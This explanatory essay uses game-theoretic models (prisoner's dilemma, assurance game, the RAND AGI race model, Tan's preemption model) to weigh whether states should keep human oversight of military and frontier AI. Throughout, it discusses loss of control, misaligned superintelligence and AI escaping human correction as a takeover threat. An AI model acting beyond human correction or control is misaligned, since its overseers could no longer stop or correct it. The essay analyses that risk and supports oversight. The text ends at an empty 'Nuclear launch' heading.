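# Human oversight of AI: strategic handicap or shared national interest?

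## What human oversight means, and the two views of what it costs

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's practical ability to approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. For a state competing with another, keeping that ability is a strategic choice as well as a safety measure. Human approval takes time, so a rival that does not require it may act sooner. Some writers conclude that oversight is a handicap that a great power cannot accept unless its rivals accept it too. Others reply that a state that loses control of its own AI is itself harmed, and so has selfish reasons to keep people in charge. Most of these writers have the United States and China in mind.

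A 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base is a small-scale example of the choice. An AI system drafted courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander picks one. According to War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*, it finished in under a minute with a 97 percent viability rating, while human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48 percent. The conditions favoured the software, because one vendor had cleaned the data beforehand and the trial lasted only two weeks. An operator called the result an "80 percent solution", which experienced planners still had to finish.

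Suppose a commander needs ten minutes to read the options and approve one. Her review takes ten of the 29 minutes with human planners, but ten of only eleven with the software, so it becomes nearly the whole delay. If the opposing headquarters lets its software choose the plan and issue the orders, it acts ten minutes ahead of her, but nobody there catches a bad plan before the orders go out. An AI laboratory whose systems write code for their own successors faces the same decision about whether a researcher must approve each change.

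### Oversight, autonomy, restraint and loss of control

The definition of oversight depends heavily on the word "practical". A commander who clicks "approve" every few seconds is present, but she cannot correct a mistake because she has no time to find it. Critics raised this worry at a Washington hearing in September 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, similarly argues in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that unless states define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders in wartime could come to rely on the machine's recommendation. In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi reached an understanding that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", in the words of the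 US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). The understanding leaves the standard for practical oversight open, and neither side has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

AI autonomy is the range of consequential actions that an AI system may take without human approval. More autonomy usually means less oversight, but not always. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* explains that automated air defences fire without asking anyone, but only within narrow parameters that a human set in advance, so people still decide what the system may shoot at. AI that nominates and ranks targets is harder to classify. During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, Palantir's Maven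 Smart System, running Anthropic's Claude model, helped to generate and prioritise targets, a judgement that people used to make. The article concludes that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it, for instance by agreeing now on which judgements remain human. A military that does this changes the form of its oversight without necessarily giving it up.

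Restraint is a state's choice to keep human oversight even though removing it would be faster. A state that keeps human oversight because its software is poor has not shown that it is willing to hold back, and its rival would be unwise to count on its restraint once the software improves.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) applies the term to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that greatly exceeds humans at almost all cognitive work. In this case, developers lose any meaningful ability to constrain the system's behaviour, even if it begins to act in ways they did not intend. If an AI system targets the wrong building, its operators have not lost control of it as long as they can switch it off, however serious the error. Removing oversight is also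 different from losing control, because a government that drops an approval step can reverse that decision for as long as it can still pull the system back. How often removing oversight leads to loss of control depends partly on the misalignment risk, the probability that the system pursues aims its operators did not intend.

Three settings will recur, and the balance between speed and danger differs in each.

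- In nuclear launch, a state gains from speed mainly if its weapons would not survive an attack long enough for people to decide. The Soviet Union and the United States recognised this in a joint statement of 1990, which gave priority to highly survivable forces in order to remove the incentive to strike first. An error here could start a nuclear war.
- With battlefield weapons, speed may pay every day. A faulty system can kill civilians or widen a war, though it will not normally destroy the state that fielded it.
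- In AI research done by AI, both quantities may be very large. Katzke and Futerman suggest that automated research could produce a feedback loop, with each system helping to build a better one. That would magnify the value of a small lead. It would also leave little time to develop methods of control, and methods that worked on one generation might fail on a much stronger one.

### Keeping oversight is different from pausing

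Much of the literature on AI races compares building a system with not building it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman ask whether a state should develop superintelligence at all. A state that keeps AI under human oversight still develops and uses it, but more slowly than it otherwise could.

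A model from RAND, a US research organisation, comes closer to the choice about oversight. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) imagine two countries racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses, once and at the same time as the other, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that shifts resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI whatever they choose, even if both choose the baseline. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first.

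The incentives to cheat differ between a moratorium and a joint commitment to oversight. A state that breaks a moratorium alone is the only one pursuing the prize, whereas a state that drops oversight alone, in a race already under way, can at most raise its chance of winning from one half to near certainty. Cheating on a moratorium therefore tends to offer more. But a moratorium removes the danger of the unbuilt system altogether, while supervised development only reduces it, so a state has slightly less to lose by abandoning a joint commitment to oversight. A finding about moratoriums does not carry over to oversight without recalculating these incentives.

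### The handicap view and the shared-interest view

On the handicap view, oversight puts only the careful side at a disadvantage. Requiring approval delays action, and in war or in a race for a decisive technology, the delay can mean acting too late. No authority above states can make the rival wait. Liao says that China's People's Liberation Army has sought AI precisely to decide faster than its adversaries. If he is right, an American commander who insists on ten minutes of review should expect an opponent not to wait that long.

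The stakes are higher for advanced AI. Abraham and colleagues list what the first country to achieve AGI might gain: influence over standards, new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Katzke and Futerman, expects superintelligence to give those who have it "complete dominance over those who don't." Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a single contest. In the model, mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but each side's incentives lead to mutual sabotage.

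People who hold this view can accept that AI might escape control. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, explain well why a sober government might race anyway. Suppose the United States is close to building ASI and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 percent. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control. Building then carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and stopping carries 20 percent, so a state that cares above all about survival builds. The conclusion depends on the estimate for China. If an agreement lowered that estimate to 5 percent, the same reasoning would favor stopping.

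The shared-interest view rests on the danger that ASI poses to the state that builds it. Katzke and Futerman start from the racers' premise that ASI could overwhelm any military on earth, and point out that such a system, once out of control, would threaten its builder as much as any other state. They add that a decisive advantage requires capabilities to grow very fast, since rivals could otherwise catch up or intervene, and that control is hardest when growth is fast. A race makes this worse by drawing effort from control research into capability research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists loss of control alongside two older dangers, losing the race and provoking a war that might turn nuclear, and concludes that unless the superpowers cooperate, AI itself may win the race and all humanity lose. It also disputes the handicap view's account of the rival, since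 only Washington so far appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. That is compatible with Liao's remark about the Chinese military, because an army can want faster decisions in battle while its government has no crash programme for ASI.

Katzke and Futerman designed their argument for people who believe AI could bring a decisive advantage, and it is strong against them. It applies less to a government that expects steady, moderate gains. They also take no position on how likely loss of control is, which leaves their case incomplete, because a very bad outcome with a tiny probability may not deter anyone. On the battlefield, the case for shared interest needs other support. War on the Rocks' article on targeting argues that good oversight is itself a strategic advantage, since the West's influence rests on the belief that law and independent scrutiny restrain its use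 of force. That may well be true, but it is hard to weigh against a difference of ten minutes.

Contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) disagree about whether haste is dangerous. Sarah Kreps sees the danger in a long, murky period before AGI, when states may misjudge each other's capabilities, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage answers that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will grow as the technology advances. Kreps's argument depends as much on transparency as on speed, and a state that drops oversight to get ahead has little reason to be open about it.

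### Four payoffs, two games

This dispute can be modeled formally as a game in which two states each choose whether to keep oversight ("cooperate") or drop it ("defect"). Each state's result depends on both choices, so there are four possible results, each with a customary name and letter.

- Temptation (T): the state drops oversight while its rival keeps it.
- Reward (R): both keep oversight.
- Punishment (P): both drop it.
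- Sucker's payoff (S): the state keeps oversight while its rival drops it.

A state's best response is the choice that gives it the best outcome, given what its rival does. If one choice is the best response to everything the rival might do, it is a dominant strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later named it. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. The payoff order is T > R > P > S. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the state in the row and the second is the payoff to its rival. Only the order of the numbers matters.

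| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival keeps oversight | Rival drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps oversight | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| State drops oversight | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival keeps oversight, the state gets 3 by dropping it and 2 by keeping it. If the rival drops it, the state gets 1 by dropping it and 0 by keeping it. Dropping oversight is therefore the dominant strategy, so both states drop it and each gets 1, when each could have had 2 if both had kept it. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* applies the same ordering of payoffs to citizens who would like others to pay for national defence. Governments solve that problem by imposing taxes, but states have no government above them to do the equivalent.

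The assurance game, which political scientists also call the stag hunt or the trust dilemma, goes back to the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. He described hunters who can trap a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one can leave to chase a rabbit. The game's payoff order is R > T > P > S.

| Assurance game | Rival keeps oversight | Rival drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps oversight | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
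| State drops oversight | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here each side does best by copying its rival. Keeping oversight gives a payoff of 3 rather than 2 if the rival keeps it, and dropping oversight gives 1 rather than 0 if the rival drops it. The game has two equilibria, one in which both sides keep oversight and one in which both drop it, and both sides prefer the first.

The two tables use the same four numbers, with only temptation and reward swapped. The two views therefore disagree only about whether a state is better off dropping oversight alone, which gives it a lead but risks loss of control, or having both sides restrained. Abraham and colleagues' model becomes one game or the other depending on whether the advantage of being first outweighs the danger of acceleration, and it switches at a certain level of risk. The familiar argument "if we don't, they will" means that keeping oversight alone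 is worse than both sides dropping it. This is true in both games, so the argument doesn't settle the disagreement.

The dilemma disappears under two of the other possible payoff orders. In deadlock (T > P > R > S), each state prefers both sides dropping oversight to both keeping it, so there is no bargain to strike. In harmony (R > T and S > P), each state does best to keep oversight whatever its rival does, so neither needs a bargain.

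### Cooperation under the security dilemma

Glenn Snyder applied these models to relations between states in a 1971 article, *"Prisoner's Dilemma" and "Chicken" Models in International Politics*. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst result for both sides. Abraham and colleagues count the article among the works that showed how two countries can lock themselves into results that neither can escape by acting alone. Most writing about AI races draws on Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

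Jervis opens with Rousseau's stag hunters because cooperation ought to be easy for them. All of them want the stag most. Yet one may leave his post because he does not understand the situation, cannot resist a passing rabbit, or suspects that another hunter is unreliable. If he voices the suspicion, the others become more likely to defect, which makes his own defection more reasonable. States face further problems. A government that is content today cannot bind its successors, and it may seek resources or territory abroad to protect what it has. Many of the ways a state makes itself safer also make other states less safe, which is the security dilemma. For example, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and any country with a coast had reason to fear that navy.

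Planners can easily misread the game they are in. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered a railway to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It examined what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both built, and it favoured building. Jervis notes in a footnote that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. In the terms above, its author had estimated T, S and P but not R, so he could not tell whether he faced a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

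Jervis argues that cooperation becomes more likely in either game when mutual cooperation brings larger gains, cooperating alone does less harm, exploiting the other side brings smaller gains, mutual defection is worse, or each side more strongly expects the other to cooperate. A state's fear of losing control of its own AI favors cooperation because it makes both exploitation and mutual defection less attractive. The danger that the rival's AI escapes works against cooperation if the harm crosses borders, because the restrained state may then suffer the rival's accident as well as its lead.

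Of these influences, Jervis thinks the harm from being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly. A hunter who will starve tonight without food may chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does before acting. The main disagreement in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb was whether the country would be safe if Russia got the weapon first. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough, and advocates thought catastrophe would follow.

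The same disagreement now appears in the debate about AI. If Aschenbrenner is right about dominance, a state that keeps oversight while its rival drops it may be finished. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could give anyone a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. He argues that such a strike would be enormously complex and impossible to test realistically, and that the defender could respond with decoys and other delivery systems. On his account, the restrained state could fall far behind in wealth and conventional arms and still be safe from invasion, so it would have time to insist on human approval. But Jervis observed that leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, and Karl Mueller, also in the volume, makes the same point about AGI. Even if Fearon is right, a government that believes its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear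 forces may act as if the sucker's payoff were ruin.

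## The level of risk at which dropping oversight stops paying

The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game differ only in whether T, the payoff for cheating on a restrained rival, is higher or lower than R, the payoff for mutual restraint. The risk of losing control lowers T, and two published models can be used to calculate how high that risk must be before T falls below R. The models give different thresholds because restrained states build nothing in one, while in the other they keep building but more carefully.

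### If restraint means that nobody builds

The simpler model appears in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026. Two states each decide whether to build ASI. If neither does, nothing happens and both get 0. Otherwise the payoffs depend on four quantities:

- W is the value of winning, that is, of building ASI first and keeping control of it.
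- L is the value of losing, which puts a state at the mercy of its rival's ASI. It is negative.
- D is the value of the catastrophe that follows if the winner loses control. It is also negative, and it falls on both states.
- p is the probability that the winner loses control.

The model assumes that only the first ASI matters, because it could defeat any later one or stop a rival from finishing it. Two racing states have equal chances of being first. The winner takes from the loser, so winning is exactly as good as losing is bad (L = −W). Each payoff is an average of the possible results, weighted by how likely they are:

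- R = 0
- T = (1 − p)W + pD
- S = (1 − p)L + pD
- P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD, which shrinks to pD when L = −W

A state gains on average from building alone only while T is above zero, that is, while (1 − p)W is greater than p|D|, where |D| is the size of the catastrophe. Once p exceeds W / (W + |D|), it loses on average. At every risk between 0 and 100 percent, P stays below R because a race brings some chance of catastrophe and no average gain, and S stays below P because a state that sits out the race cannot win it. The game therefore changes type only where T crosses zero.

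If W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the threshold is 10 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, a state that builds alone gets 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50.

| Risk of 5 percent | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0, 0 | −1.40, 0.50 |
| State builds | 0.50, −1.40 | −0.45, −0.45 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, building yields 0.50 and holding back yields 0. If the rival builds, building yields −0.45 and holding back yields −1.40. Both sides therefore build and end up with −0.45 each, when both could have had 0 by holding back. At a 20 percent risk, the same calculation gives an assurance game, in which each side does best to hold back if the other does.

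| Risk of 20 percent | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0, 0 | −2.60, −1.00 |
| State builds | −1.00, −2.60 | −1.80, −1.80 |

Building alone now loses a point, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. If it expects the rival to build, it will build as well, because −1.80 is better than −2.60.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of |D| to W. It is 50 percent if catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if catastrophe is 99 times as bad. The post responds to Hunter Ash, a commentator who dismisses most worries about AI safety and argued that states cannot deter each other from building AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". On this model he is right only about a government that values world dominance as highly as it dreads extinction. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on the same question,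 quotes a common objection that goes further, made in 2025 by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Taken alone, that objection includes W and L but leaves out D, which amounts to putting the threshold at 100 percent.

The post treats a ratio of nine as conservative, since catastrophe here means a permanent loss of human control and probably extinction. A reader replied that the winner might get to shape the whole future according to its own values, so W could equal or exceed |D|. The same reader doubted that real decision-makers think this way, but added that an ageing ruler might hope that ASI would let him live indefinitely. The ratio therefore depends on what particular leaders want, which no engineering study can settle. Some estimates of p are public, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk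 have each put it at 10 percent or more, which meets or exceeds the threshold for a ratio of nine.

The threshold does not depend on L, the payoff for losing the race. This surprises many people, since fear of losing to China drives so much of the American debate. Setting L at −100 in the first table leaves the threshold at 10 percent. A state that builds alone cannot lose the race, and if neither state builds there is no race to lose, so neither T nor R includes L. A larger loss does make S much worse, which matters when a state is unsure of its rival. Ash's main worry, that the other side would build in secret, is about this uncertainty, which the threshold does not address.

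If the loser gives up less than the winner gains, racing has a positive average value before counting the danger. With L at −0.5, each racer gains 0.25 on average. Below a risk of about 2.7 percent, both prefer racing to joint restraint, so the game is a deadlock. It is a prisoner's dilemma between 2.7 and 10 percent, and an assurance game above that.

### If both sides go on building

In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, the baseline and accelerated strategies can stand for keeping and dropping oversight. The first country to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, which represents the extra danger. A country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival has a chance x of being first, and x is less than one half. The payoffs are:

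- R = (A + B)/2
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c
- P = (A + B)/2 − c

Subtracting R from T leaves (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, so a state gains by dropping oversight alone as long as (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Here 0.5 − x is the speed advantage, the amount by which dropping oversight raises a state's chance of arriving first, and A − B is the first-mover advantage. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is smaller than their product, and if c is larger it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the payoff order of the assurance game.

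Suppose A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3. Dropping oversight raises the chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent. That gain is worth 0.2 × (10 − 4) = 1.2, which is the threshold for c.

| Cost of the extra danger | Both keep oversight (R) | State drops it alone (T) | Both drop it (P) | State keeps it alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| c = 2 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 |

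In the first row, the state gains 0.2 by dropping oversight while its rival keeps it, and in the second it loses 0.8. In both rows, it gains 1.2 by dropping oversight if the rival already has. The cost c cannot deter it then, because the rival's choice has already imposed that cost on both states.

This threshold still depends on B, although the other doesn't depend on L, because two restrained states are still racing. Each has an even chance of coming second and can lower that chance by dropping oversight, so fear of defeat directly increases the temptation to drop it. If coming second meant subjugation, worth −10 instead of 4, the gap between first and second would grow from 6 to 20 and the threshold would rise from 1.2 to 4, so the state would accept more than three times as much danger. If the second country could expect 8, perhaps because the winner had promised to share the benefits,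 the threshold would fall to 0.4.

The RAND model fits oversight better than the LessWrong post, which describes a moratorium. The post's 10 percent threshold has little bearing on oversight without estimates of how much faster the unsupervised side would be and how much danger the supervised side avoids.

The two models can be combined to calculate this level of risk. The calculation uses the payoffs from the first (1 for winning, −1 for losing, −9 for catastrophe) and the race from the second, with x = 0.3. For now, it assumes that supervised AI is perfectly safe and that, if either side drops oversight, the danger applies whoever wins. If both states keep oversight, each gets an average payoff of 0. A state that drops oversight alone wins 70 percent of the time and loses 30 percent, for an average of 0.4 if no catastrophe occurs. With a catastrophe risk of p, its payoff is 0.4(1 − p) −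 9p, which falls to 0 when p is about 4.3 percent. If dropping oversight made victory certain, the threshold would be 10 percent, the same as for the moratorium. If it raised the chance of winning only from 50 to 55 percent, the threshold would be 1.1 percent. A smaller speed advantage therefore lowers the risk at which oversight becomes worth keeping, provided the rival keeps it too.

Even supervised AI will carry some risk, which both states bear in any case, so the comparison turns mainly on how much risk oversight removes. Consider a pessimist who thinks that AI would escape control 18 percent of the time without oversight and 15 percent of the time with it. Both figures are well above 10 percent, so on the moratorium model she should be content to build nothing if her rival does the same. But if both states are going to build anyway, oversight removes only 3 points of risk, and with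 x = 0.3 a state still gains by dropping it. An optimist who puts the two risks at 6 and 1 percent would break a moratorium but keep oversight if her rival did. People who cite alarming estimates of extinction risk as a reason for states to keep humans in charge often overlook that these estimates support oversight only to the extent that oversight reduces the risk.

Abraham and colleagues list many assumptions that further work could relax, including that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Suppose instead that a careful state that wins the race produces a safe AGI. If one state drops oversight, the danger then materialises only when that state wins, which happens 70 percent of the time. With the numbers above, T becomes 8.2 − 0.7c and falls below R when c exceeds about 1.7, so the prisoner's dilemma persists to a slightly higher c. S becomes 5.8 − 0.7c, while P remains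 7 − c. Once c passes 4, the game becomes harmony, because a state does better by keeping oversight even when its rival has dropped it, since its 30 percent chance of winning is also a 30 percent chance of a safe outcome. In RAND's version, a harmony game requires the careful side to be the more likely winner, which the researchers reasonably consider unrealistic. The result depends on whether a careful winner could contain the rival's careless project, or at least finish before that project did any harm.

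### The "Manhattan Trap"

Neither model explains why the risk should be high. Katzke and Futerman try to derive it from the beliefs of the people who want to race. They named their paper after proposals for an American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended one for AGI. Their argument has two premises, both taken from the advocates of racing:

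1. ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For this, the jump in capability must be sudden, and the ASI must be able to defeat existing deterrents, nuclear forces above all.
2. States understand what ASI would do, and act rationally to protect their own survival.

From these premises they derive three dangers, which a state would have to get past in turn.

The first is war. If a state believes that its rival is about to acquire a weapon that cancels its nuclear deterrent, a limited attack on the rival's data centres and chip factories may look less dangerous than waiting, especially if a cyberattack or conventional strike seems unlikely to bring nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to escape this danger. Its adversaries might not have noticed the importance of ASI, but then there would be no race to win. The project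 might stay secret, but its electricity use, supply chains and staff would be hard to hide, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might think that it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that no time remained for safety. If spies can copy the model, the American lead disappears, but a rival that cannot steal the model has more reason to attack.

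The second danger is loss of control, which the sudden growth assumed in the first premise makes more likely. The last is the concentration of power at home. Whoever controls the ASI, whether a company, a project leader or a group of security officials, would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, making a coup far easier. An American victory could then end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect.

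A project with a 10 percent chance of failing at each of the three barriers would pass all of them only 73 percent of the time. The paper concludes that both states would rather leave ASI unbuilt, and that each would build it only if it expected the other to. It calls this a trust dilemma, but its payoff table does not quite show one, apparently because of a misprint. As printed, when one state builds, the other gets 2 for holding back and 1 for building too, so holding back is always better. Swapping the payoffs for the two outcomes in which only one state builds gives the game described in the text.

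The first premise makes catastrophe worse, but it also makes winning more valuable, because mastery of the world is an enormous prize. If both grow in proportion, the threshold does not change. The second premise affects the threshold more, because a state that seeks only survival wants ASI chiefly to keep its rival from having it. If the rival is not building ASI, winning is worth little, so W and the threshold are both close to zero. With W = 0.1 and D = −9, the threshold is about 1.1 percent.

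Their example of a state on the brink of ASI, with a 90 percent chance of keeping control and a 20 percent fear that China will build if it does not, fits this reading. If Chinese dominance and loss of control both score −1 and everything else scores 0, building is worth −0.1 and stopping −0.2, so the state builds entirely out of fear. If victory is instead worth 0.5, building is worth 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35, which beats stopping even if China has renounced ASI for ever. With China out of the race, the state would stop only if victory were worth less than about 0.11, one ninth of the size of the catastrophe, which is the same threshold as before.

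So the argument succeeds against a government that races for safety, but it is weaker against one that races for supremacy, as some advocates want. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's call for a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" with AI. The third danger they describe partly answers this, since ordinary Americans may have little to gain from a victory that costs them their democracy. But the few people who would control the system might value victory differently, and they may also be the ones advising the president.

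The first danger applies less well to dropping oversight. A foreign government that might bomb a superintelligence project is much less likely to attack over an army or laboratory removing an approval step, which it may not even be able to see. Concentration of power applies better than one might expect, because an official who must approve an action can also refuse an unlawful one, so removing approvals leaves fewer people able to refuse.

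Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, made the underlying point years before these models. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues for seriously considering how to prevent dangerous machines altogether, rather than having careful people build them before careless people do. *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023) adds that one side can win a conventional arms race by pulling ahead, whereas here the winner may be the AI itself. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that companies' visible racing does not prove that an arms race is under way, and that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". Young (2025) analyses when cooperation on AGI would be both desirable and stable, and Abraham and colleagues draw on that paper's comparison with nuclear arms control.

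### Would states race whatever the risk?

The opposite view is that no level of danger would stop the race. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states racing for AGI would build a product with a 50 percent chance of exploding, which nobody would do in a normal market. They would do so because a catastrophe would fall on everyone while only the winner would get the prize, and because they consider certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty worse than probable ruin. The article uses the term "suicide region" for the zone in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe but fear the other side's success more.

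The term has a formal version. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states that each have the option of deploying an AGI. Its value if it works as intended is V, and the probability that it does so is π. Deployment costs I, and a failure costs each state D, written here as a positive number. The state that comes second receives a share s of the value. Leading and following are then worth:

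- Leader: (1 − s)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: sπV − (1 − π)D

A state hurries to deploy if leading is worth more than following. The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels. With s = 0, the state prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

Let V = 1, D = 9, π = 0.8, I = 0.08 and s = 0. Leading is then worth −1.08 and following −1.80, so the state deploys even though it expects a loss. It would expect a gain only if V were above 2.35, but it deploys once V exceeds 0.1 because it fears being second. The suicide region lies between those two values. Raising D to 90 leaves the lower limit unchanged and raises the upper one to about 22.6. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring any state.

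The algebra is correct, but it leaves out the case in which nobody deploys, which would be worth 0, more than either −1.08 or −1.80. Tan acknowledges that the model treats the opponent's acceleration as the default, since it describes a race already under way, whereas RAND's model describes the choice before the race begins. In every table above, a state does prefer to build if its rival will build. When I and s are both zero, Tan's upper limit falls where 1 − π equals V / (V + D), which is the LessWrong post's threshold in different notation. Tan's model and the post therefore give the same risk level above which building alone isn't worthwhile, but they make different assumptions about whether a state can expect its rival to wait.

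The same difference explains why they draw opposite lessons from nuclear weapons. The post treats the decision to use nuclear weapons as an assurance game. In its illustrative numbers, each side gets 0 if neither strikes and −4 if both strike. If one side strikes while the other holds back, the attacker gets −2 because the victim retaliates, and the victim gets −5. The payoffs in a sufficiently dangerous AI race have the same order. Tan argues that waiting keeps a state alive in a nuclear standoff, so the size of the catastrophe counts against striking. With AGI, Tan reasons, waiting gives a state no protection, because the rival's failure would ruin it too. But waiting leaves a state unprotected only if the rival deploys.

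Tan partly concedes this. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival was far from being able to deploy, the leader could ignore the pressure and prioritize safety. But a lagging state might rush out an unsafe system first if monitoring showed that its rival was about to deploy. A state that is ahead and confident of staying ahead therefore has much less reason to drop oversight than the phrase "suicide region" suggests.

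The last claim to test is that defeat is as bad as extinction, or worse, which means setting L equal to D, at −9. In the moratorium model, the temptation threshold does not change, for the reason already given. At the article's 50 percent risk, a state sure of its rival's restraint would get −4 by building and 0 by waiting, however much it feared defeat. In the oversight model, where both states keep building, fear of defeat has a large effect. With x = 0.3, the risk at which dropping oversight stops being worthwhile rises from about 4 percent to about 29 percent. A government that sees defeat as equivalent to extinction will accept a lot of risk to avoid it, but above some level of risk it would still prefer that both sides kept human oversight.

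Fear of defeat also decides how a state answers a rival that is already racing. The post assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. In the discussion under it, the writer noted that if the loser's AI could escape as well, restraint might be best whatever the rival did. Suppose each of two projects carries a separate risk p. With L = −1, joining the race is not worth the added danger once p exceeds one ninth, about 11 percent, so above that level a state should hold back even if its rival does not. With L = −3 the threshold is 25 percent. With L = −9 it is 100 percent, so a state should always join. The handicap view is strongest here, because it requires only the beliefs that the rival will go ahead regardless and that nothing could be worse than losing to it.

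The second belief is hard to defend for a state that cares about survival. The scholar Nathan Sears, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, pointed out that a nation cannot outlive humanity, so human extinction would include national defeat and every other loss. Conquered peoples usually recover. The physicist Arthur Compton, recalling the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, held that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. The physicists then calculated that the risk was very small. A government may rank defeat and extinction differently if its leaders would not survive defeat or if it expects a murderous conqueror.

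Distrust of the rival's competence gives a state one more reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, a larger catastrophe makes leading more attractive, because leading reduces the chance of that catastrophe. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and sets it at D multiplied by the difference between the two chances, which is 0.9 in this example. Several heads of AI companies have justified their own haste this way. But the premium depends on the leader's system being safer than the rival's, so a state that drops oversight to arrive first reduces the premium, and loses it entirely if its own chance of being safe falls to 70 percent.

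One way to weaken the incentive to race is to make second place less bad, as in RAND's formula. In Tan's model, with the numbers above, the follower would need about 49 percent of the prize for competing states to wait as long as their joint interest requires. The alternative is a penalty for unsafe deployment, but *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) objects that only an authority with power over states could impose one, and proposes a voluntary fund that would pay for safety research out of the gains from racing. States that will not agree to restraint seem unlikely to promise each other half of the prize, though a smaller share would still reduce the incentive to race.

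*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) gives another reason for pessimism. Overfishing begins as a prisoner's dilemma and becomes an assurance game as the fish disappear, because nobody gains from an empty sea. The players can see the damage, and they meet year after year. With AGI, the essay argues, the prize does not shrink, the decisive round may happen only once, and governments cannot see a rival's failures of control. They may therefore go on believing that they can race and win. The one way out the essay identifies is evidence. If racing makes loss of control more likely, defecting is worth far less than it appears, and the payoffs move towards an assurance game once both governments know this.

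The p in all these formulas is therefore the risk as governments estimate it. A government that puts the risk at 5 percent when it is really 20 percent will use the first of the two tables at the start of this section. It will see a gain of 0.50 from building alone and will build, although its actual expected result is −1.00.

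## What a state gains in speed by removing human approval

A government may race when it should not if it underrates the danger of racing or overrates the benefit of speed. Removing human approval saves time only if everything else has to wait for that approval. The commander in the Nellis example needs ten minutes to review a plan that software wrote in one. If her aircraft then take an hour to reach their targets, dropping the review cuts the operation from 71 minutes to 61. If the crews can prepare while she reads, dropping it may save nothing.

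### Nuclear launch

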